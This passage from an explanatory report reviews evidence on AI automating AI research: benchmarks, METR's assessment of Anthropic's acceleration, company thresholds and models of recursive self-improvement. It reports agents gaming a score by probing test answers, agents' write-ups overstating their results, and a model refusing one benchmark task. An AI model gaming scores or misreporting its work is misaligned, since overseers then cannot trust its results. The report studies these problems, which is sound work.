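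People had chosen the problem, the models, the data and the score, and had given each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Agents without those directions soon settled on similar ideas but still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers had. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they worked many more hours and were inventing methods while the researchers were tuning old ones.

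The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. For example, an agent could find the correct answer to a test question by changing only that answer, resubmitting everything and seeing whether the score rose. The researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

The best method also worked on other data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports scores of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the score of the best human-tuned method. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues then applied a method that had originally scored 0.78 to a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, but the gain of half a point was within the noise. They suspect that their trial was too crude, but they also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models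 and data they worked with.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated experiment design from coding. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a fixed agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on a single chip and reported the results. The model then chose the next experiment, until it had used 40 hours of chip time or five days had passed. The eight tasks included choosing training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same tasks with the same coding agent but no AI help with the design. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

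The main measure is a compute multiplier:

chip hours the expert needed / chip hours the model needed

with both counted up to the same score. An expert who needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20 gives the model a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3 on average, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are few tasks and results differ greatly between them. (Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight, though leaving that task out for everyone barely changes its figure.) An average run cost $282, while an expert's cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

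Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, while their final scores have kept doubling every 14.6 months. Recent models therefore reach a good result much sooner than their predecessors did, but their best results are improving no faster than before.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for originality. None contained a component missing from the published literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Of the experts' entries, 72% combined published techniques, 20% followed a standard recipe and 8% modified a known component. TasteVal therefore can't show whether models invent less than people do, because doing well on it didn't require inventing anything.

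In a further experiment, the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, because real projects rarely have a clear measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop isn't statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts had worked with the scoring method visible.

Models also do well against published methods when a program can score the result. *RSI-Forge* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used agents to turn recent papers in 18 fields into automatically scored tasks. Four models had three attempts at each of 120 tasks and beat the paper's method on 68. Nearly all the winning attempts involved more than adjusting settings. But an agent had reimplemented each paper's method within a limited compute budget, so some of the originals might have done better. The papers were also a selected group, since only 2,117 of the 10,800 screened met the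 requirements, which included a score that a program could calculate and a method that didn't need too many resources to run.

### Interpreting results and picking the next step

Anthropic used records of its own researchers' work to test whether Claude could choose better next steps than they did. It looked for moments between January and March 2026 when a researcher using Claude Code had taken a detour, such as chasing the wrong cause of a crash. It gave various Claude models the session up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

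All 129 moments came from cases where the researcher was known to have gone astray, so a win rate above 50% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If a researcher goes astray at a share h of all such moments, the model's overall win rate is roughly

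0.64h + 0.20(1 − h)

This is 24% if one in ten of the researcher's choices is a detour, and it exceeds 50% only if more than two thirds are. A model could still be useful as a second opinion, but the researcher would need to know when to follow its advice, and Anthropic identified the bad moments with hindsight. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence of progress because each model faced the same moments.

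In TasteVal, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. The transcripts show that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. With scores as noisy as nanochat's, an agent that works this way would build on gains that were due to chance.

Models have become better at predicting the results of experiments before anyone runs them, which saves chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best predictions closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the limit set by random variation.

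### Choosing a question

No program can score a research question when it is proposed, so tests of how well AI judges questions compare its judgments with those of people. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers rated them and discussed their disagreements. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

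With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank one model above another. It does suggest that skill at other work doesn't guarantee good judgement of proposals. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. On the remaining pairs, Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how closely a proposal answers the question it was given.

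Researchers often disagree too, and their estimated agreement before discussion was only 53%. It reached 77% after the team kept only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence and pairs with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. TASTE therefore measures agreement with experts on cases where they are sure, and they may still be wrong about which project would succeed.

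*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals written by AI agents with the papers that people published in the same field in 2026. The agents had read the field's literature up to the end of 2025. They often found the directions that people went on to pursue, but were much worse at turning a direction into a concrete approach. Expert reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from AI, gave their lowest ratings to proposals with no counterpart among the human papers, which suggests that these were not generally good ideas that people had missed.

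A short prompt can make it look as if an AI chose the research problem when people did. For Anthropic's result on the Riemann hypothesis, a staff member who isn't a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model. The prompt contained no expertise, but mathematicians had long considered the hypothesis important. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) warns that generic prompts can hide the human expertise that goes into choosing problems, training models and verifying solutions.

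### From a question to a finished paper

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which people had recently developed and which lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen this method. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, they achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, respectively. Two newer models did better but did not fully match the method, even though they already knew of it.

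The agents' write-ups overstated what they had achieved. Owen and Bye answer the question in their title with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Unreliable reports make cheap research less useful, because someone has to repeat the analysis before acting on it.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents more freedom, posing the central questions of two unpublished papers and asking the original authors to grade the answers as conference submissions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when data in tables no longer resembles the data a model was built to handle. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 for model use, plus credit for chips.

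The authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the literature reviews impressive and the first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were disappointing. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after five. The other tried several ways of detecting the change in the data, then argued that no method of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded that paper, called this inference "a huge leap".

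Both projects failed despite feedback. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the researchers later identified, and the agents' own reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any of fifteen rounds. The agents needed to start again, but instead they narrowed their claims and added caveats. Both projects ended with more than half of their model budget unspent. Unlike the agents in Owen and Bye's test, these agents reported negative results honestly, but their prose was so dense that the researchers struggled to tell what they had done.

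A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made most of the same mistakes. Given the question about tables, it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It did find a real dataset, whereas the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

Two projects are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers. They had also already answered the questions in their own way, after months of work and with far more computing power. The agents had to submit a paper, so they could not just report that they had failed. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The reviews were so blunt that bias alone is unlikely to explain the rejections.

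Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. One of three papers by the system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. But a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes, and reviewers are inconsistent. When a leading conference sent the same papers to two separate committees, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee.

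### Why the results differ

| Study | What AI did | What people supplied | What judged the result | AI compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Designed, ran and interpreted experiments | Problem, data, score and starting directions | A fixed score | Far ahead |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Designed and interpreted experiments; a second AI ran them | Problem, data and score | A fixed score | Ahead |
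| Anthropic's next-step comparison | Suggested one step | The rest of the project | Claude, with hindsight | Ahead where the researcher had gone astray, behind elsewhere |
| Baig and colleagues | Chose between proposals | Ratings of the proposals | Experts' preferences | Behind |
| Owen and Bye | Devised, tested and reported a training method | The goal | Gain relative to a human method | Far behind |
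| Kirgis and colleagues | Everything after the choice of question | Question and budget | The original authors | Far behind |

With a fixed score, agents can try hundreds of ideas and keep whatever works. Anthropic suggests that this volume might make up for weak judgement. In an open-ended project, trying more ideas helps much less if the agent can't tell a bad idea from a bad test of a good one. Kirgis and colleagues' agents received plenty of criticism, but they gave fatal objections about as much weight as minor ones.

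Owen and Bye's test also had a measurable goal, so having one isn't enough by itself. Success there seems to depend on whether known techniques can reach the goal. Both models and experts could do well on TasteVal by combining published methods, but matching Self-Distillation Policy Optimization required an idea the agents had not read about.

The choice of test cases also affects how AI compares with people. Wen and colleagues' problem was unusually well suited to automation, as Anthropic says, and the next-step comparison started from researchers' mistakes. But Owen and Bye compared agents with a human idea that had already succeeded. Most human ideas fail, and a typical researcher given the same few thousand dollars might also have fallen well short of that result.

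Some of the disagreement may reflect the age of the models. Opus 4.8, which failed both of Kirgis and colleagues' projects, scored 0.84 on TasteVal, slightly below the experts, while the newer Opus 5.5 scored 2.3. Anthropic had also limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which could have lowered its score in Owen and Bye's test. Current models might do better, but in TASTE, two models that were among the best at general agent work judged proposals with accuracy close to chance.

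How much this matters depends on what most AI development involves. Anthropic argues that new ideas as significant as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents could greatly speed up a company's progress while people still chose the questions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are already improving at about twice their earlier rate. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended.

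Such agents may help safety research less than capabilities research. Anthropic notes that safety research more often involves problems with no clear measure of success, such as working out whether a model is being deceptive. If AI mainly speeds up work that a program can score, companies could build stronger models faster than they learn to check them.

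## How much AI already speeds up AI research at the companies

AI that can't finish a research project by itself can still save people time on most of the steps. Estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic alone range from about 2 to 12 times, mostly because they measure different things.

### Four measures of a speed-up

A company can measure AI's effect on its work in several ways, and one measure can rise a lot while another rises only a little. It can count the code its engineers produce or ask its staff how much more they get done. It can also measure the speed of research, meaning how quickly it finds better algorithms, data and training methods, or how fast its models improve.

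Suppose an experiment takes a researcher five days, two to write the code and three to run it and study the results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the coding takes a quarter of a day and the whole experiment takes 3.25 days, so the researcher finishes experiments only about 1.5 times as fast. Running several experiments at once would help, if the company has enough chips.

AI progress comes both from better methods and from training each new model with more computation. If each normally contributes half of the progress, doubling the speed of research on methods makes overall progress only 1.5 times as fast. Research would have to go three times as fast to double the overall rate.

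Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from a doubling of progress to the help that researchers must be getting. Cotra estimates that the company would have to discover better methods two to three times as fast. Discovery takes people to have ideas and chips to test them, and Cotra's simple model gives the two equal weight:

R ∝ L^½ × C^½

Here R is the pace of discovery, L is the work researchers get done and C is the computation available for experiments. If C stays on its old path, L must grow four to nine times as large for R to double or triple. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the current multiplier for L at perhaps 10, with substantial uncertainty. On this model, researchers' work can increase tenfold while the rate of progress doubles.

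| Measure | What it counts | Figure for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Code written | Lines merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 |
| Output as staff judge it | Work done with AI, compared with what staff think they would have done without it | 4 times in March 2026, 12 times in October |
| Speed of research | How quickly the company finds better methods | 2 to 3 times, inferred by Cotra from the rate of progress |
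| Rate of progress | How quickly models' test scores rise | About 1.9 times the earlier rate |

### Anthropic's internal figures

Before Claude Code launched in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. Anthropic considers this a conservative count, because its software misses some of Claude's lines and the code not credited to Claude includes files that other programs generate. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

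Output per engineer is a better measure of speedup than the share of code Claude writes. An 80% share could mean that people write as much as before and the total is five times as large, or that Claude has taken over four fifths of the old workload and the total hasn't changed. Output per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude became able to run code, not just suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer.

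Anthropic calls this figure of 8 times "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. A model may write 300 lines where a careful engineer would have written 100. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human-written code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026.

Human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and a separate Claude reviewer now checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws. When Anthropic ran this reviewer over past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

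In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. This restriction matters because counting other work at its full human cost would overstate its value to the company. For example, without Claude, Anthropic would probably not have paid anyone to spend four years on the 800 fixes that Claude made in April.

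Anthropic expects the true gain in March was somewhat lower than 4 times, partly because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Models have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between perceived and measured speed is still a reason to distrust surveys.

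Anthropic relied on an earlier staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence either way because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

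The 12-times figure is even weaker evidence because it comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, where staff voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Enthusiasts may be more likely to vote, and the wording differed from the March survey, so the two results do not show that the benefit tripled in seven months. Cotra notes that 12 is close to the tenfold gain calculated above, but both numbers are so rough that the match adds little.

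### OpenAI's account

OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company has met this goal by its own measurements. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

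OpenAI's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and their usage is growing faster than other teams'. They contribute code faster and run more experiments, and their agents succeed more often at increasingly complex tasks. OpenAI does not expect overall progress to increase in proportion to these measures, because research has many other potential bottlenecks. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or release a system.

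OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), treats lines of code, number of experiments and an index of model capability as separate outputs. The results were uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

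An AI "intern" that finishes just under half of its half-day tasks alone can save a researcher a lot of time if the researcher can quickly tell which ones succeeded, but almost none if checking each result takes as long as doing the work.

The agents are also expensive. Udinmwen reports that some researchers' agents used up to $23,000 of computing a day. Over 250 working days, that would come to $5.75 million, far more than most researchers earn. So output per researcher can rise steeply while output per dollar, which matters more for an improver gain, rises much less.

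### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The companies' own figures measure code and activity better than they measure progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first detailed attempt by outsiders to measure progress using a company's internal records.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, although METR did not ask for or receive permission to try those models itself. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

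The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index, which Epoch AI designed, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. A single test can't track several years of progress, because one that is hard for an early model is too easy for a later one.

METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so a year at the later rate raises scores nearly as much as two years at the earlier rate.

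Mowshowitz points out that the results from public models alone could be read as a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise the same rate as before. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which let it place unreleased models on the same timeline. Including the newest of these raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a lasting increase in the rate, rather than a one-time jump, more plausible.

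The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how difficulty is spread across the tests. Suppose one model solves 80 of 100 easy problems where its predecessor solved 50, and the next model solves 15 of 100 hard problems where its predecessor solved 5. Comparing the two improvements requires knowing how much harder the hard problems are. Under other assumptions about difficulty, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

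When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic may also have had a slow stretch before October 2025. If so, catching up could look like acceleration even if the field as a whole has sped up only modestly.

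Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this on the index and on evidence they could not publish, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Some informed people had predicted a smaller speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

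The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which a benchmark can score. Agents do much better on those than on open-ended research, so abilities that matter for building a successor could be improving more slowly. Anthropic's benchmarks are also running out of hard problems, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

Progress could have sped up for reasons other than AI, such as more chips or more staff. METR, which had Anthropic's records of how much computation went into training, confidently ruled out faster growth in that computation as a cause. Steady growth would not explain the acceleration. If a company quadrupled its training computation every year both before and after October 2025, computation would contribute the same amount to progress in each period.

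METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It guesses that by October 2026 AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Combined with the index, this would mean that 0.72 of the extra 0.9 came from AI, and that without AI the rate would have been about 1.2 times the old one. The 80% is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up to credit to AI.

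The interviews are evidence that AI speeds up research, but they don't show by how much. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". The acceleration METR measured is mainly in the work of people using AI tools.

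Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR ruled out only the computation used for training. Experiments use computation too, and a company whose researchers can suddenly test more ideas has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is again research labour, from people or AI, and C is the computation used for research and development. Suppose AI makes L four times as large. That alone multiplies progress by 4^0.55, or about 2.1. If the company also quadruples the chips for experiments, progress increases by another factor of 4^0.45, or about 1.9, and becomes four times as fast in total. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the gain and chips contribute 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by labour's 55% share attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI.

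The calculation shows how much Anthropic had reason to increase its experiment computation, which may differ from how much it did. Chips are scarce, and a chip running an experiment can't be used to train a large model or serve customers. If Anthropic increased its experiment computation by less than the formula assumes, AI deserves more of the credit.

Part of the disagreement is also about whether to attribute the effect of the extra chips to AI. METR could reasonably do so if the chips were worth having only because AI had made researchers so productive. That approach suits the question of what would have happened without AI, since neither the extra ideas nor the extra chips would have been there. But anyone asking whether a limit on chips would slow progress should count the effects of the ideas and the chips separately. Tadepalli is concerned with the effect of such a limit, and argues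 that the result favours rules that restrict computation for research.

Measuring recursive self-improvement also requires counting the effect of the chips separately. METR's comparison doesn't isolate how much better the company became at improving its models, because the starting model, the staff and the experiment budget all differed between the two periods. Its evidence still makes some gain likely, since researchers who can test an idea in an afternoon instead of two days should get more from the same chips. But the gain could be considerably smaller than a factor of two.

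### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Outsiders can't settle this dispute because METR's reasons for the 80% figure and the data that would test Tadepalli's objection are not public. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that had not already been published, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say where the redactions affected its conclusions and list what they covered, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

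Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the argument.

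The secrecy makes METR's independence more important. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though the companies give it free use of their models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about that division.

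Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, finds the central result significant despite these limits. That seems right about the direction of the change, since the index, the interviews and Anthropic's own statements all indicate that progress is faster and that AI contributes substantially. The public evidence is much weaker on whether the factor is nearer 1.3 or 3, and weaker still on the 80% figure.

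### Company thresholds

The exact factor matters because Anthropic has written one into its safety policy. Under the July 2026 version of the policy, as Cotra describes it, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when two conditions hold. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models improving at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the work. It must also be plausible that the doubling comes from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computation or other inputs.

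In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR saw, gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

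According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning has to come before the danger to be useful. METR had also argued in its May review that AI could substantially speed up research, and so add to the risk, well before it automated all research.

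By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Whether it has depends partly on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with an average over 19 months, whereas the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's best earlier stretch was 20% faster than that average, METR's ratio of 1.9 falls to about 1.6. However, the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects, and AI need only be a plausible cause. Even Tadepalli's lower estimate of AI's share might be enough to meet the requirement on cause.

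The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, also sets two, but with different thresholds.

| Policy and level | What it takes to reach the level |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because of AI |
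| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | A research agent better than any human scientist, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The company has used the model to make AI progress substantially faster than historical rates |
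| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at about the same total cost |

If AI doubled a developer's rate of progress, the developer would meet Anthropic's condition for acceleration and probably Google DeepMind's. It would still be far from the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level, though it could also reach that level by building a good enough research agent. OpenAI's High level is about how much AI helps researchers, so a company could reach it while its models improved only slightly faster than before.

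A company may notice too late that it has reached a level based on the rate of progress. It needs several months of scores to tell a faster trend from a single good model, and by then it may have used those models to build others. Levels based on what a model can do give earlier warning, but a model's ability to help is only loosely related to how fast the whole company makes progress.

### Proposed laws

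Legislators also have to choose what to measure. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. According to the magazine Reason, Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. A broad reading of that definition covers what Claude already does at Anthropic every day, while a reading limited to systems that build their successors without people doesn't yet cover any publicly known system.

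In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that a company with a much stronger new model should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. Regulators would have to decide what counts as "much stronger", but they wouldn't have to determine how much of a company's progress came from AI. Limits on research computation, which Tadepalli favours, wouldn't require that either. A regulator can count chips more easily than it can measure a speed-up, provided the company can't hide chips or relabel experiments as something else.

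## Whether the speed-up would feed on itself, and the risk if it did

AI could make research at a company twice as fast and leave it at that pace. It could also produce a better AI that makes research four times as fast, then a third that makes it faster still. The case for expecting this, and for fearing it, needs five premises:

1. AI does a growing share of AI research.
2. That research makes AI better at research.
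3. Each advance raises research productivity by more than the next advance gets harder.
4. No other input, such as chips or data, holds the process back.
5. People lose the time or the ability to correct what the process builds.

Premises 1 to 4 give an acceleration that sustains itself. Adding premise 5 makes it a route to catastrophe.

### AI does a growing share of the research

Few dispute that AI is contributing more to AI research. METR attributed most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

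An ordinary user can now have AI carry out a small version of the whole job of building and improving a language model. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking a commercial AI to train the largest language model it could in its current environment. From that single prompt, it trained a small model from scratch. When Conitzer asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated many changes, apparently with some success. The resulting model was far weaker than the AI that built it, as expected with so little computing power.

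Even if AI does a growing share of AI research, people may still do the steps that limit its speed. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only ten times as fast. Mowshowitz cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Agents' failures on open-ended projects suggest that the remaining tasks are harder to automate than the earlier ones, which this kind of extrapolation does not account for.

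### The research makes AI better at research

AI may be able to improve only some of the things that determine how good a model is. If so, progress would speed up for a while, then stall as the things AI can't improve become the bottleneck. Similarly, a faster kernel can save only the kernel's share of training time. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Some processes also have little room to improve. For example, a routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast.

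AI could also get much better at AI research without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, concentrated in software, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, while messier fields lag.

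Progress on narrow tasks might lead to broader abilities, for example if a system built to win benchmarks discovered how to learn a new job from a few examples. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects something like this. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but AI's progress on problems with checkable answers, above all in mathematics, changed that view. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

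### Each advance helps more than the next one gets harder

A feedback loop does not have to accelerate. An economy, for example, uses some of its goods to build machines that make more goods, yet it can grow at a steady rate for decades. In Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, the condition for acceleration is that each doubling must take less time than the one before.

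A model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 makes this precise. Let A be the level of a company's software, measured by how little computation it needs to train a model of a given ability. If A doubles, the same model needs half the computation. Let L be research effort. Then

growth rate of A ∝ L^λ × A^(−β)

λ is the return to research effort. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort doubles the pace. The other exponent, β, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the pace halves once A has quadrupled, unless effort rises.

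When people do the research, L grows only as fast as the company can hire. Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. AI changes this because better software also provides more or better AI researchers on the same chips. In the simplest case, L rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

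As A rises, progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, stays steady if they are equal, and slows down if β is larger. Each doubling of A takes 2^−(λ − β) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
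| Third | 9.1 months | 12 months | 15.8 months |
| Tenth | 3.4 months | 12 months | 41.8 months |
| All ten together | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |

The difference starts small and becomes enormous. In the left-hand column, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into 7.7 years. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for this mathematical case. No real system can follow such a curve to its end. Genewein and colleagues note that friction normally bends the growth of finite systems into an S shape long before that point, but nobody knows where the bend would come for AI research.

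A single doubling of the pace fits either case. Suppose A first doubles in 12 months, and coding agents then make research twice as fast, once and for all. With λ − β = 0.2, the next two doublings of A take 5.2 and 4.5 months. With −0.2, they take 6.9 and 7.9 months. The first doubling after the agents arrive is therefore faster than the one before it by a factor of 2.3 in one case and 1.7 in the other, and METR's estimate for Anthropic is too imprecise to distinguish between those factors. Only later doublings would show whether the times were getting shorter or longer.

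A new method has sped up AI progress before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

### Recursive criticality

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition by a different route. The central quantity resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the number of people each patient infects:

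R = χa / σ

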